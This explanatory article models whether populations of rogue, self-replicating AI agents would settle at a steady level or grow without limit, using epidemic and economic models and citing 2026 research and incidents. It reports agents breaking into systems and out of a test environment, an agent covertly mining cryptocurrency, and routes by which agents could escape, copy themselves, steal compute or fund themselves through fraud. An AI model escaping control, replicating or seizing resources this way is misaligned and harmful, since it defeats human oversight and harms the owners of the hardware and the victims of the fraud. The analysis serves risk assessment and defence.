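# Would rogue AI populations settle at a steady level or grow without limit?

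## What is a rogue AI population, and what are the two possible outcomes?

A rogue AI population is a set of running AI agents that no person or organisation controls and that can help add more agents. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it act, for example by running code, browsing the web, sending messages, spending money or starting other programs. The worry is that some agents could escape human control, buy or steal computing power, and use it to run more agents, which would then do the same.

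Researchers have mostly discussed rogue AI populations under the name autonomous replication and adaptation. Zhou and Freeman (2026), who work at the AI company Anthropic, describe this in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* as a model deploying and spreading itself without human control. The closest precedent is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help. A worm follows a fixed script, but an AI agent might work out for itself how to run on an unfamiliar device.

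Most of that research is about whether an agent can copy itself at all. If some agents could, their numbers might level off over months and years, or they might keep growing. Ecologists and epidemiologists have long studied the same two possibilities in animals and infections, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### What counts as one unit

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) defines a member of the population, or unit, as an active AI system rather than a machine, process or individual call to a model. A new system counts once it takes part in the population and can contribute to later attempts to add units. A controlling agent with a dozen subagents counts as one unit as long as the whole group acts as a single system.

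The rule matters most for model weights, the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that are stored as an ordinary file. Copying the file doesn't start a running system. Someone or something still has to find a machine with enough memory, install the software that runs the model, connect its tools, check that it works and keep access to the machine. Crawley and Tanaka therefore count copying weights, acquiring computing power, or moving or restarting a system as growth only if it results in one more active system that can help add others. A thousand copies of the weights on hacked disks would count as a population of zero, although they could still matter later because a surviving agent or a careless person might start them up.

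RepliBench, a 2025 set of replication tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, similarly divides the ability to replicate into obtaining resources, exfiltrating (smuggling out) model weights, replicating onto computing hardware, and persisting there for long periods. An agent could be good at exfiltrating weights but very bad at the other three.

A population can also gain units without copying existing ones. Agents could steal API keys, the credentials a customer's software uses to call a model, and run more agents at the customer's expense. They could hack into computers and install an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. They could also send their own weights to an outside server and start them there, or recruit an AI system that is already running. Crawley and Tanaka count all of these as additions, so a population's members need not be copies of one another.

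### Additions minus losses

Over any period, the change in the number of units equals the units added minus the units lost. An agent is lost when it runs out of money for computing, its access expires, or somebody detects it and shuts it down. The loss rate is the share of units lost per period. The replacement number, R, is the average number of new units that one unit adds before it is lost. The number of units rises when R is above 1 and falls when R is below 1. Epidemiologists use the same idea for the number of people one sick person infects.

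In a hypothetical population of 1,000 units, one in five drops out each week, so the average unit lasts five weeks. If each unit adds an average of 0.3 new units per week, it adds 1.5 over its lifetime, so R is 1.5. In the first week the population gains 300 units and loses 200, leaving 1,100. If it keeps growing by 10% a week, it reaches about 142,000 within a year. If units are added at half that rate, R is 0.75 and about 70 units remain after a year.

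R alone doesn't determine how fast the population grows. Growth per period is (R − 1) times the loss rate, which in the example is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10% a week. If the average unit lasted five days instead of five weeks, the same R of 1.5 would mean growth of 10% a day.

Crawley and Tanaka build the same account from the chance that an attempt succeeds. Let q be the probability that one unit's attempt to add others works, κ the average number of units a success adds, and μ the fraction of units that drop out during one attempt. Then R = κq/μ, and the population grows when q exceeds μ/κ. If a success adds two units and a fifth of the population drops out per attempt, one success in ten attempts is enough to break even, so the population can grow even when most attempts fail.

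These are averages, and a small population can die out by chance even when R is above 1. In the simplest random version of the model, where the chances of adding a unit and of dropping out stay constant, a population that starts with one unit and an R of 1.5 dies out two times in three.

With constant rates, the population grows or shrinks exponentially unless R equals exactly 1. To settle at a steady level, it needs density dependence, which means that the growth rate per unit changes with the number of units. Crowding slows growth because the easy targets go first, cheap computing power gets scarcer, and a bigger population may attract more attention from defenders. Teamwork speeds up growth if units that share discoveries and divide the labour succeed more often than units working alone.

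The table shows two cases, both with the loss rate still at one in five per week. With crowding, each unit adds 0.30 units a week when the population is tiny, and this rate falls by 0.01 for every 1,000 units present. With teamwork, each unit adds only 0.15 a week when the population is tiny, and the rate rises by 0.01 for every 1,000 units present.

| Units now | Lost in a week | Added, with crowding | Net change | Added, with teamwork | Net change |
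|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 400 | 560 | +160 | 340 | −60 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,250 | +250 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,500 | +500 |
| 12,000 | 2,400 | 2,160 | −240 | 3,240 | +840 |

An equilibrium is a population size at which additions equal losses, and both versions have one. With crowding, the equilibrium at 10,000 is stable, so a population slightly above or below it returns to it. With teamwork, the equilibrium at 5,000 is unstable. A population of 4,900 dwindles away and one of 5,100 grows faster and faster, so 5,000 is a threshold where no population would stay for long. Showing that a population would settle therefore requires showing what happens on either side of an equilibrium, as well as that one exists.

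### The two outcomes

The first possible outcome is an endemic equilibrium, a steady level above zero to which the population returns after a small disturbance. Epidemiologists call a disease endemic when it stays in a population without dying out or growing explosively.

A steady population can still be large and harmful. In the crowding example, the population stays at 10,000 only because 2,000 new units replace the 2,000 lost each week. That is about 100,000 new units a year, each needing a rented, stolen or hacked machine or account. A population of 10,000 is plausible, since according to Crawley and Tanaka, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, ran roughly that many agents at once on a single mathematics problem in 2026. A one-off clean-up that removed half the population in a day would leave 5,000 units, and the population would start growing again by about 250 a week.

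The equilibrium level also depends on conditions that can change. Cheaper hardware or more capable models would move it, and a population that followed a slowly rising equilibrium for years could look much like one growing without limit.

The other outcome is runaway growth, in which the growth rate per unit rises or stays constant, and growth ends only when the agents have used all the hardware they can reach or people deliberately suppress them. Exponential growth at a constant 10% a week is one example. The teamwork case is another, once it has passed its threshold.

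Even runaway growth must eventually stop, because the number of computers is finite. Crawley and Tanaka's model allows unbounded growth only under the stated assumption that computing power, credentials and recruitable systems have not yet become scarce. Both sides of the dispute can accept a physical limit, but they disagree about whether anything stops growth well before it. A population that had filled every machine within its reach might be stable in the mathematical sense, but it would still count as a runaway.

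Why a population stops growing also matters. Friction means the costs and losses that arise without anyone hunting rogue agents, such as computing bills, failed attempts and companies' routine software patching. Active suppression is deliberate work to find rogue units and shut them down or cut off their resources. The people who expect a bounded nuisance are right if friction alone holds the population steady, but their opponents are right if the level lasts only as long as active suppression continues. A graph of the population might look identical in both cases.

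### Break-ins, escapes and populations that sustain themselves

In 2026, "rogue AI" came to refer to several different kinds of event. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four: breaking into other people's systems, breaking out of containment, full escape, and insider infiltration. In October, Sourbut judged that the first two had happened and that the others were still hypothetical, though they might happen soon. When considering population size, it helps to distinguish an agent that breaks in, an agent that escapes with its weights, and a population that sustains itself.

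An agent that breaks in gains unauthorised access, which it can do while running entirely on its developer's own hardware. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes how Claude models entered the live systems of three organisations during security tests, after a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet. Apart from that human mistake, no containment had to fail. In another case, OpenAI's agents did break out of a test environment and went on to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us*, this was the only "breaking out" among the incidents reported by early August. The agents' weights never left OpenAI's machines, so, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, somebody could have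 unplugged the right computers as a last resort.

After an AI agent escapes, its developer can no longer shut it down directly, because the weights run on hardware the developer does not control. Escape is serious in itself, but it does not necessarily lead to a growing population. An escaped agent that paid its server bill for ten years and never started another agent would be a population of one, with an R of zero.

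A population can sustain itself only if R is at least 1 over the whole cycle, meaning that new units must themselves add units quickly enough to replace the ones that drop out. Crawley and Tanaka point out that one successful addition does not establish this.

Such a population could also arise without any model escaping. Agents could install open-weight models on hacked computers, which doesn't require stealing secret weights. They could also use stolen API keys to run on the provider's own hardware, where the provider can cut them off, which raises their loss rate. Securing the weights of the leading models would therefore not by itself rule out a rogue population.

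### Where matters stand in December 2026

No self-sustaining rogue AI population had been publicly reported in the wild by the end of October 2026. Bonifacic (2026) still treated self-replicating AI as a future development in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, a feature published on the technology site Engadget on 31 October. The summer's break-ins were not an early version of such a population either. IST thinks the agents were focused on finishing their immediate task, or appearing to finish it, and were not pursuing any broader goal.

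AI models have come closer to self-replication in tests than in real incidents. Zhou and Freeman found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified evaluations. The experimenters had removed some of the security steps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Models small enough for cheap household devices, with 30 billion parameters or fewer, could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, with small replicators possible soon afterwards. They guessed at a doubling time of days.

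That is a forecast only about whether R can exceed 1 somewhere for a while. There are two views on what happens next.

People who expect a bounded nuisance argue that rogue agents would have to compete for computing power with paying customers and with each other, while routine security work kept closing the holes they exploited. Adding more agents would become harder as the population grew. Their numbers would eventually level off without anyone having to hunt them down, though the level might still be an expensive one.

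People who expect runaway growth argue that more agents would command more computing power and combined skill, and would use both to get still more. This kind of loop is behind the warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm could take over internet infrastructure. On this view, no population level lasts unless someone enforces it. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* gives the extreme version, from a scenario exercise in which the players shut down the world's servers too late. They largely agreed afterwards that a superintelligence hiding on a few computers would probably find some way to expand.

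## Under what conditions does a self-copying population settle at a steady level?

Epidemiologists worked out an answer for infections that people can catch repeatedly, such as gonorrhoea. Their simplest model is the SIS (susceptible-infected-susceptible) model, in which a host, meaning anyone who can carry the infection, becomes infected, recovers, and can then catch it again. Kessler (2007), in *Epidemic Size in the SIS Model of Endemic Infections*, contrasts this with the older SIR model, in which nobody catches the disease twice. An SIR outbreak in a fixed population dies out because the supply of susceptible hosts only shrinks. In the SIS model, recovered hosts become susceptible again, so the infection can last indefinitely.

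Rogue agents could face either situation. If a company finds an agent on its server and wipes the machine but leaves the security hole open, another agent can copy itself onto the server the next day. The SIS model describes this case, in which hosts become available again. If every company also closed the hole, the agents would gradually run out of hosts and die out, unless new vulnerable machines kept appearing.

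### Deriving the steady level

Let N be the number of units and H the number of hosts, each with room for one unit. Let b be the number of new units that one unit adds per week when every host is free, and let m be the weekly loss rate.

When N of the H hosts already have a unit, a fraction N/H of the attempts to add units lands on an occupied host and achieves nothing. The population therefore adds bN(1 − N/H) units a week and loses mN. The rate at which N changes, written dN/dt, is the difference:

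dN/dt = bN(1 − N/H) − mN

When the population is tiny, almost every host is unoccupied. Each unit then adds b new units a week over an average life of 1/m weeks, so it produces an average of R = b/m new units in its lifetime.

At a steady level dN/dt is zero. Dividing by N leaves b(1 − N/H) = m, so the fraction of hosts still free, 1 − N/H, must equal m/b, or 1/R. Rearranging gives the steady level, N*:

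N* = H(1 − 1/R)

The population fills hosts until each unit only just replaces itself. With an R of 1.5, that happens when two-thirds of the hosts are free, because 1.5 × 2/3 = 1. The earlier crowding example, which settled at 10,000 units, uses this equation with 30,000 hosts.

### Why the population returns to that level

The growth rate per unit, b(1 − N/H) − m, falls steadily as N rises. It is positive below N* and negative above it, so the population returns to N* after a disturbance in either direction.

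*Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) uses a more formal test that also shows how fast the population returns to equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable if the slope of dN/dt against N is negative there. The slope is b − m − 2bN/H. At N* this equals −(b − m), which is negative whenever R is above 1, and a small disturbance fades at the rate b − m. With b = 0.3 and m = 0.2, that is about 10% a week, so an extra 1,000 units would shrink to about 370 after ten weeks. At N = 0 the slope is b − m, which is positive when R is above 1, so a population of zero is unstable and even a few units tend to grow.

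If R is below 1, N* is negative, so the only possible equilibrium is zero. *Steady-state analysis of networked epidemic models* (2023) reports that the infection approaches its endemic level from any starting number except zero when R is above 1, and dies out from any starting number when R is 1 or less. *Deterministic Models in Epidemiology* (2020) gives a numerical example, using a version of the model with births and deaths in which a tenth of the population starts out infected. The infection settles at 44% of the population when R is 1.8 and disappears when R is 0.6.

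Ecologists know this pattern as logistic growth, and the equation can take their form:

dN/dt = (b − m)N(1 − N/N*)

The population follows an S-shaped curve. With 100,000 hosts, b = 0.3 and m = 0.2, a population of 100 units takes about 58 weeks to reach half its steady level and 88 weeks to reach 95% of it. After six months it has about 1,300 units, compared with about 1,350 under pure exponential growth, so an observer could not tell from those six months which of the two curves it was following.

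### What H, b and m stand for with rogue agents

H is the number of hosts, or places to run a unit, that the agents can get. A host might be a hacked computer with enough memory, a server the agents can afford to rent, or a stolen API key. A server with room for five units counts as five hosts. H is much smaller than the number of computers in the world, and it depends on how skilled the agents are and how small a machine can run a capable model.

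Some hosts might be AI systems that are already running, since recruiting one also adds a unit. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how readily an agent takes over another's bad behaviour. They gave agents a half-finished harmful task, presented as work in progress, and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups, the agents carried out the harmful action in 40–95% of cases, compared with 0–5% on normal tasks. Wu and colleagues describe this in epidemic terms, but by "infection" they mean that an agent adopts an unsafe plan. An infected agent would count as a new unit only if it went on to help add others, and the experiment tested only one handover.

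The rate b combines how often a unit tries to add others, how often it succeeds, and how many units each success adds. In Crawley and Tanaka's notation, b is κq divided by the length of an attempt, where κ is the number of units a success adds and q is the probability that an attempt succeeds. They hold κ constant, whereas the SIS model in effect lets it fall linearly to zero as the hosts fill up.

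The loss rate m may include both friction and active suppression, and the equation is the same whatever the mixture.

### A worked example

The table uses 100,000 hosts and b = 0.3 per week, and varies only the loss rate.

| Loss rate per week (m) | R | Steady level | Units lost and replaced each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 66,700 | 6,700 |
| 0.15 | 2.0 | 50,000 | 7,500 |
| 0.20 | 1.5 | 33,300 | 6,700 |
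| 0.25 | 1.2 | 16,700 | 4,200 |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the loss rate from 0.20 to 0.25 halves the population, and raising it to 0.30 eliminates it. The last column shows why the number of agents caught is a poor measure of progress. Defenders who raised the loss rate from 0.10 to 0.15 would catch more agents each week while the population fell by a quarter. If they then raised it to 0.25, they would catch fewer because the population would be smaller.

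The bottom row doesn't show how long the decline can take. When R is exactly 1, the population still shrinks because some copying attempts land on occupied hosts, but the decline slows as the population gets smaller. Falling from 10,000 to 5,000 takes about 33 weeks, and falling from 5,000 to 2,500 takes another 67. Defenders who wanted the agents gone within a year or two would have to reduce R well below 1.

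Patching shrinks H, but how much it helps depends on how the agents look for targets. Suppose a patch permanently closes a third of the 100,000 hosts, with m at 0.2. If agents have to attack a machine to find out whether it is patched, a third of their attempts are wasted. That cuts b from 0.3 to 0.2 and R to 1, so the population dies out. If agents can spot and skip patched machines without slowing down, b stays at 0.3 and the population falls only to 22,200.

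Chance could still wipe out a population at its steady level, but this is a realistic risk only when there are few hosts. Kessler shows that above the threshold, the expected number of infections before extinction grows exponentially with the number of hosts. For R = 1.5 and m = 0.2, the formulas imply that a population with 100 hosts, and so about 33 units, would last roughly two centuries on average after settling. With 1,000 hosts it would last far longer than the age of the universe, so in practice only a change in H, b or m would end it.

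### A second way to persist: repeated escapes

A population can also hold steady with R below 1, as long as new units keep arriving from outside. Several human diseases persist this way. The infection lives in animals and occasionally jumps to a person (a "spillover"). Each time, it spreads to a few other people and then dies out, until the next spillover.

Mummah, Hoff and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface*, derive the expected number of human cases per spillover from animals by adding up the generations of infection. The first case causes R further cases on average, those cause R² more, and so on. For R below 1, the sum 1 + R + R² + … equals 1/(1 − R). Their list of infections includes MERS, a respiratory disease that people catch from camels, with an R of 0.45 between people, and Lassa fever, which comes from rodents, with an R of 0.73.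 An average MERS spillover would therefore lead to about 1.8 cases, including the first, and an average Lassa spillover to about 3.7.

Records of human monkeypox illustrate this arithmetic. Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013), in *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, analysed 209 cases from 1980 to 1984 in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. Of these, 147 people caught the disease from animals and 62 from other people. The average chain was therefore 1.42 cases long, and each case infected about 0.30 other people on average (R = 62/209). They call such short-lived outbreaks "stuttering chains".

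For rogue agents, the counterpart of a spillover is a new escape. A generation is the average lifetime of an agent. If 50 agents escape per generation, the population contains the latest 50, the 50 × R agents that the previous batch added, the 50 × R² from the batch before that, and so on. The total settles at the number of escapes per generation divided by (1 − R), which gives 250 agents when R is 0.8 and 1,000 when R is 0.95.

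So a small improvement in the agents' ability to replace themselves can quadruple the population, even though R never reaches 1. The improvement also makes the population look more self-sufficient than it is. At an R of 0.95, other agents have added 950 of the 1,000 units, and only 50 are fresh escapes. But if escapes stopped, the population would eventually disappear. With five-week generations, it would take about 13 years to shrink from 1,000 units to one.

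A head count alone doesn't show whether new arrivals or copying sustains a population. Saldaña, Stollenwerk and colleagues (2024) simulated human outbreaks fed by an animal reservoir in *Modeling spillover dynamics*. A disease that spilled over often but could not pass between people looked almost the same as one that spilled over a hundred times less often but had an R of about 0.9. At an intermediate spillover rate, the disease with an R of 0.9 produced brief bursts that resembled an ordinary epidemic wave. A short surge in rogue agents would therefore be weak evidence that R had passed 1.

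Defenders can shrink the population by preventing escapes or by lowering R, which means hindering agents that are already loose. Halving the number of escapes halves the population whatever R is. Halving R achieves little when R is small, but at an R of 0.95 it cuts the example population from 1,000 to about 95. Formulas from Mummah and colleagues imply that halving R reduces the population more than halving escapes does when R is above two-thirds.

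Escapes still matter when R is above 1, because they give the population repeated chances to get started. Saldaña and colleagues note that an infection starting with n cases has a (1/R)^n probability of dying out by chance. If R is 1.5, a lone escaped agent has a two-in-three chance of founding no lasting population. If ten escape, the chance that none of them founds one falls below 2%. Even after a clean-up that removed every agent, the population would probably return unless escapes also stopped.

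*Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) applies this mathematics to AI agents and shows that a constant flow of escapes leads to a steady level, whereas a growing flow can make the rogue population grow without limit even though every lineage dies out. The flow might well grow if it tracked the number of agents in ordinary use. It appears to be zero for now, since Sourbut judged in October that full escape was still hypothetical. People could also release agents deliberately. Every model that copied itself in Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) is publicly available, and the paper warns that even attackers with few resources may soon be able to release such agents.

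### The assumptions behind a steady level

The SIS result assumes that losses rise with the population, the supply of hosts is limited, and units do not improve. A population sustained by escapes can settle at a steady level without a limit on hosts, but only if R stays below 1 and the rate of escapes does not keep growing.

Losses keep pace with population growth if m stays constant or rises. This is plausible for friction, since ten times as many agents have ten times as many bills to pay and passwords that expire. It's less plausible for losses that depend on human work. Suppose all losses in the example came from defenders who could remove a fifth of the agents each week, but never more than 5,000. They would reach that limit at 25,000 agents, and the population would then climb to about 78,900 instead of stopping at 33,300. Palisade's researchers have a similar worry about agents scattered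 across many machines, which would have "no single off switch". But a larger population might be easier to notice, which would raise m and lower the steady level. Crawley and Tanaka suggest adding this effect to their model.

It is safe to assume that hosts eventually run out, since hardware is finite, but H can change before then. For an ordinary worm, H is the number of machines with a particular flaw, so patching that flaw reduces H. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that devises a new attack for each machine it meets and runs its own language model on the machines it captures. It spread through a test network of Linux, Windows and smart devices by exploiting common weaknesses. For a worm like this, patching one flaw removes only the machines that have no other flaw it can exploit. H would then depend on the worm's ability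 to devise attacks as much as on the machines.

Units do not improve if b changes only through crowding. Even modest departures from this condition can change the outcome. *Deterministic Models in Epidemiology* cites an SIS model in which the contact rate varies and the infection has several stable levels, so the level it settles at depends on its starting level.

People who expect runaway growth mainly reject this last assumption, arguing that agents would get better at adding units as their numbers grew. They don't also have to reject the assumption about losses, because Crawley and Tanaka's model produces runaway growth even though it removes the same fraction of units at every population size.

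However, improvement alone cannot push the population past H. In the example, with m at 0.2, doubling b raises the steady level from 33,300 to 66,700, and multiplying b by ten raises it to 93,300, still short of the 100,000 hosts. If H is small and fixed, even very capable agents remain a limited nuisance. They could become much more than that only if H is already very large, or if it would grow as the agents became better at breaking into machines or paying for them.

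## Would running costs and competition keep numbers down?

For agents that rent their computers, money limits the supply of hosts, because an agent that can't pay its bill shuts down no matter how many servers are available. In *On the Loose*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in September 2026, Dean Ball calls running costs the only limit on copying that is intrinsic to AI. Most software costs almost nothing to run once written, whereas a large language model needs expensive chips and electricity for every hour it works. Ball thinks nearly all the other limits would have to come from people and their institutions.

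Ball expects some agents to support themselves on gig-work platforms such as Upwork and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and to undercut one another until they earn only "subsistence" pay. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent "self-sovereign" if it pays for its own operation without a human sponsor. In its example, an agent charges $5 for a job such as designing a poster and spends $0.75 on running costs, leaving $4.25 that could go towards a copy. But the copy could offer the same poster for $4, and the next copy for $3, until the price was close to $0.75 and no agent had anything left to spend on copies.

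### The break-even number

A niche here means one source of income, such as a type of gig work or fraud. Suppose a niche pays rogue agents a total of S dollars a year no matter how many of them work in it, and running one unit costs c dollars a year. With N units, each earns S/N on average. If that is more than c, the surplus can pay for more units. If it is less, some units run out of money. Numbers therefore stop near the point where S/N equals c, which gives

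N = S/c

If S is $200 million and c is $10,000, the niche supports 20,000 units. At 10,000 units, each would earn $20,000 and could pay for a second. At 25,000, each would earn only $8,000 and the population would shrink. The level is therefore stable, as in the earlier crowding example. Halving c to $5,000 would double it to 40,000.

Losses lower the break-even number, because the surviving units have to pay for replacements. If setting up a unit costs k dollars and the yearly loss rate is m, each unit must earn c + mk a year to keep numbers steady, and the break-even number becomes S/(c + mk). Suppose k is $2,500, to cover new accounts, a small cash reserve and failed attempts. If one unit in five drops out each week, as in the earlier examples, the population has to replace itself 10.4 times a year. Replacing units lost to expired accounts and failed payments then adds $26,000 a year to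 each unit's $10,000 running cost, so the niche supports only about 5,600 units.

Qu and colleagues likewise distinguish the stage where agents can pay their running costs from the stage where their lineage can last. The second stage also requires an R above 1, meaning that new agents start up faster than others go offline.

Much depends on the assumption that S is fixed, since more agents might find more customers or victims. If quadrupling the number of units doubled their total income, the population would still settle, but halving c would raise it from 20,000 to 80,000 instead of to 40,000. If total income rose in proportion to the number of units, each unit would earn the same however many there were, and income would not limit the population until the customers or victims ran out.

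### What a unit costs and what it earns

At current prices, $10,000 a year is near the low end of what it costs to run an agent. The models in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* could run on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip that rents for $1–2 an hour, or on two of the newer H100s for $5–8 an hour. The table applies those prices to agents that run non-stop, ignoring losses.

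| Computing cost per hour | Cost per unit per year | Units that $200 million a year supports |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $8,760 | 22,800 |
| $2 | $17,520 | 11,400 |
| $5 | $43,800 | 4,600 |
| $8 | $70,080 | 2,900 |

Besides chips, Qu and colleagues count outside tools, storage, transaction fees and failed attempts as costs. But one server can often run several agents at once, which lowers the rent per agent.

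A unit that runs short of money might also economise instead of shutting down. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, a sceptical essay by a security researcher, points out that an agent would know exactly when its resources would run out and could accept lower accuracy to make them last longer, for example by switching to a smaller model. A shortage of money could therefore result in a larger number of weaker agents, and a head count would understate how much the shortage had weakened them.

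Evidence about earnings is much thinner. Qu and colleagues mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within one week. At $1 an hour, a week of computing costs $168, so an agent that kept this up would about break even. But it earned roughly ten cents a post, and a thousand agents doing the same would compete for the same readers. Qu and colleagues point out that most benchmarks test agents on isolated tasks, whereas a self-supporting agent has to keep finding work, avoid bans and adjust when the pay changes.

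As of mid-June 2026, the anonymous Rogue AI Agent Tracker listed no cases of lasting persistence in the wild and no agent that had acquired new infrastructure independently. The tracker can only include cases that somebody has noticed, and a careful agent would try to hide. Still, nobody has publicly shown that even one rogue agent can cover its own running costs for a long period.

### Competing with lawful agents

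Rogue agents would have to compete for gig work with agents run by companies. A company can run its agents on the newest models, buy computing power in bulk and sign contracts that a customer can enforce. A rogue agent would have to rent computers under a false name or from sellers who ask few questions. It would also have to get past identity checks and bans on automated accounts, which Qu and colleagues count among the main obstacles to self-supporting agents.

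Once competition has driven prices down to cost, even a small cost disadvantage can push an agent out of the market. If a lawful agent can produce a poster for $0.50, the price falls towards $0.50, and a rogue agent with costs of $0.75 loses up to $0.25 on every sale. As long as lawful agents can meet all the demand for posters, poster sales can't support any rogue agents.

Lawful agents have also become much better workers. The Remote Labor Index, which Qu and colleagues cite as evidence that agents can earn more than they cost, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). That makes it more plausible that an agent could cover its costs with freelance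 work, but it also raises the standard a rogue agent would have to meet. Anthropic can close customer accounts, so a rogue agent would have to keep stealing access to a model like that or use a weaker one.

Companies may also take the profitable work before rogue agents can. If running agents is profitable, companies will rent more chips and run more agents, which lowers the price of the work and raises the price of the chips until little profit remains. By the time a rogue agent could do the same work, there might be no profit left to sustain it.

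This argument came up in a debate that began with *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024). Segerie reasoned that if a GPU, the kind of chip that runs AI models, costs $1 an hour, an agent that can reliably earn $1 an hour has started something like an exponential process. Segerie was worried about this but still expected numbers to level off, leaving a population that, like an endemic virus, would be hard to shut down.

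Critics replied that rogue agents would live on the fringes of society, with people constantly trying to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies, with far less computing power. If they spent millions of dollars on chips, they would attract the same attention as any large criminal organisation.

The critics have a good case that such agents would struggle to become a leading power, but an agent can persist without keeping up with the leading companies, as long as it covers its costs. Rohlf makes a similar distinction, judging that legitimate online work would probably pay for running and copying an agent but not for training new models. Such a population would depend on models released by others for most of its improvement. Rohlf also thought replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, partly because no model could yet exploit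 software flaws well enough. The self-copying worm that Guan and colleagues built in 2026 has made that reason out of date.

Lawful companies compete only for lawful work, so they wouldn't limit what rogue agents could earn from crime. Ball suspects that many agents would turn to crime because it sometimes pays better, and opposes a full ban partly because it would push more of them into it. Qu and colleagues add that an agent set up for honest work could drift into fraud by pursuing whatever earned most. As lawful agents get better at ordinary work, rogue agents that can't match them would therefore have more reason to turn to crime.

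### Crime, stolen hardware and cheaper models

The money in crime is large compared with the cost of a unit. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier and asks for a payment. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts the losses at $2.9 billion in 2023. The $200 million niche in the example is about 7% of that, and the full $2.9 billion would pay for 290,000 units at $10,000 each. But the fraud takes more than persuasive emails. In the paper's simulation, the attacker already had access to the company's email accounts, and the language model's only task was to write to employees. Rogue agents would also have to launder the money and compete with human fraudsters, many with AI tools of their own.

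Other crimes bring in similar sums. According to Rohlf, the average ransomware payment in 2024 was about $5 million, enough to run 500 units for a year. Rohlf also cites estimates that North Korea stole $600 million to $1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, enough to run 60,000 to 100,000 units for a year. North Korea's hackers have state backing, so their thefts are weak evidence of what an agent could steal today, but they do show that online theft can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

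METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, treated fraud as a serious potential source of income for rogue agents in its *Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), and found no decisive barrier to their reaching large numbers. It had already defined the underlying ability in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). To meet that definition, an agent had to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and turn money or other resources into more computing power. It didn't have to steal its own weights, because somebody else might already have leaked them.

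The technical obstacles have shrunk since then. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reported that GPT-5 succeeded half the time at software tasks that take about 2 hours and 17 minutes, far below an estimated threshold of several weeks for autonomous replication. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the length of task that agents can complete has doubled roughly every four months. At that rate, the 2 hours and 17 minutes would have grown to about 36 hours, nearly a working week, by December 2026. Open-weight models have already copied themselves from start to finish in Zhou and Freeman's simplified tests, so copying may require less capability than the estimated threshold implied, although earning enough to cover their running costs for months might still require models to reach it.

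METR's work has also broadened, and its *Progress Report* (2025) lists the risk of losing control of AI across the whole industry, measurement of dangerous capabilities, and methods for monitoring AI behaviour. The 2024 threat model is therefore best read as an early argument that large numbers of rogue AIs were possible. It came out before the break-ins of 2026 and before anyone had seen models that could replicate from start to finish.

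Stolen hardware changes the calculation more than any improvement in earnings, because it removes the computing bill. Rohlf notes that agents needn't buy anything if they can break into underused machines on the internet. If half of the units in the example ran on hacked machines, the average bill would fall to $5,000 and the same $200 million would support 40,000 units. If nine in ten did, the same money would support 200,000. If every unit did, S/c would no longer set a limit, and the population would again depend on how many machines the agents could break into and how quickly they lost them.

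Stealing computing power would also reverse rogue agents' disadvantage against lawful ones. A unit on a hacked machine could design the poster for almost nothing and undercut a company that pays rent. It could also use the machine to make money directly. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes a Chinese AI agent that secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. However, many hacked machines lack the memory for a capable model, and owners reinstall or unplug them, which may raise the rate at which units are lost.

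Cheaper inference (running a trained model) affects the number of agents differently in fraud and gig work. Cheaper chips don't reduce the amount fraud victims lose, so S stays the same and halving c doubles the number of units. In gig work, competition passes the saving on to customers. Suppose customers want 100 million small jobs a year, each agent can do 5,000 of them, and the price has fallen to the running cost of $2 a job. The work then supports 20,000 agents on a total income of $200 million. If c halves, the price drops to $1 and total income to $100 million, but the jobs still need 20,000 agents. Numbers rise only if lower prices lead customers to order more work.

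Open-weight releases also raise the limit on rogue populations by giving rogue agents better models for free. Clark (2026) argues in *Into the mist* that once such models can support long-running agents, companies can no longer control the agents through their own platforms, and the agents will spread according to how much computing power is available. Each release also narrows the gap between rogue agents and their lawful competitors, at least until companies bring out better models.

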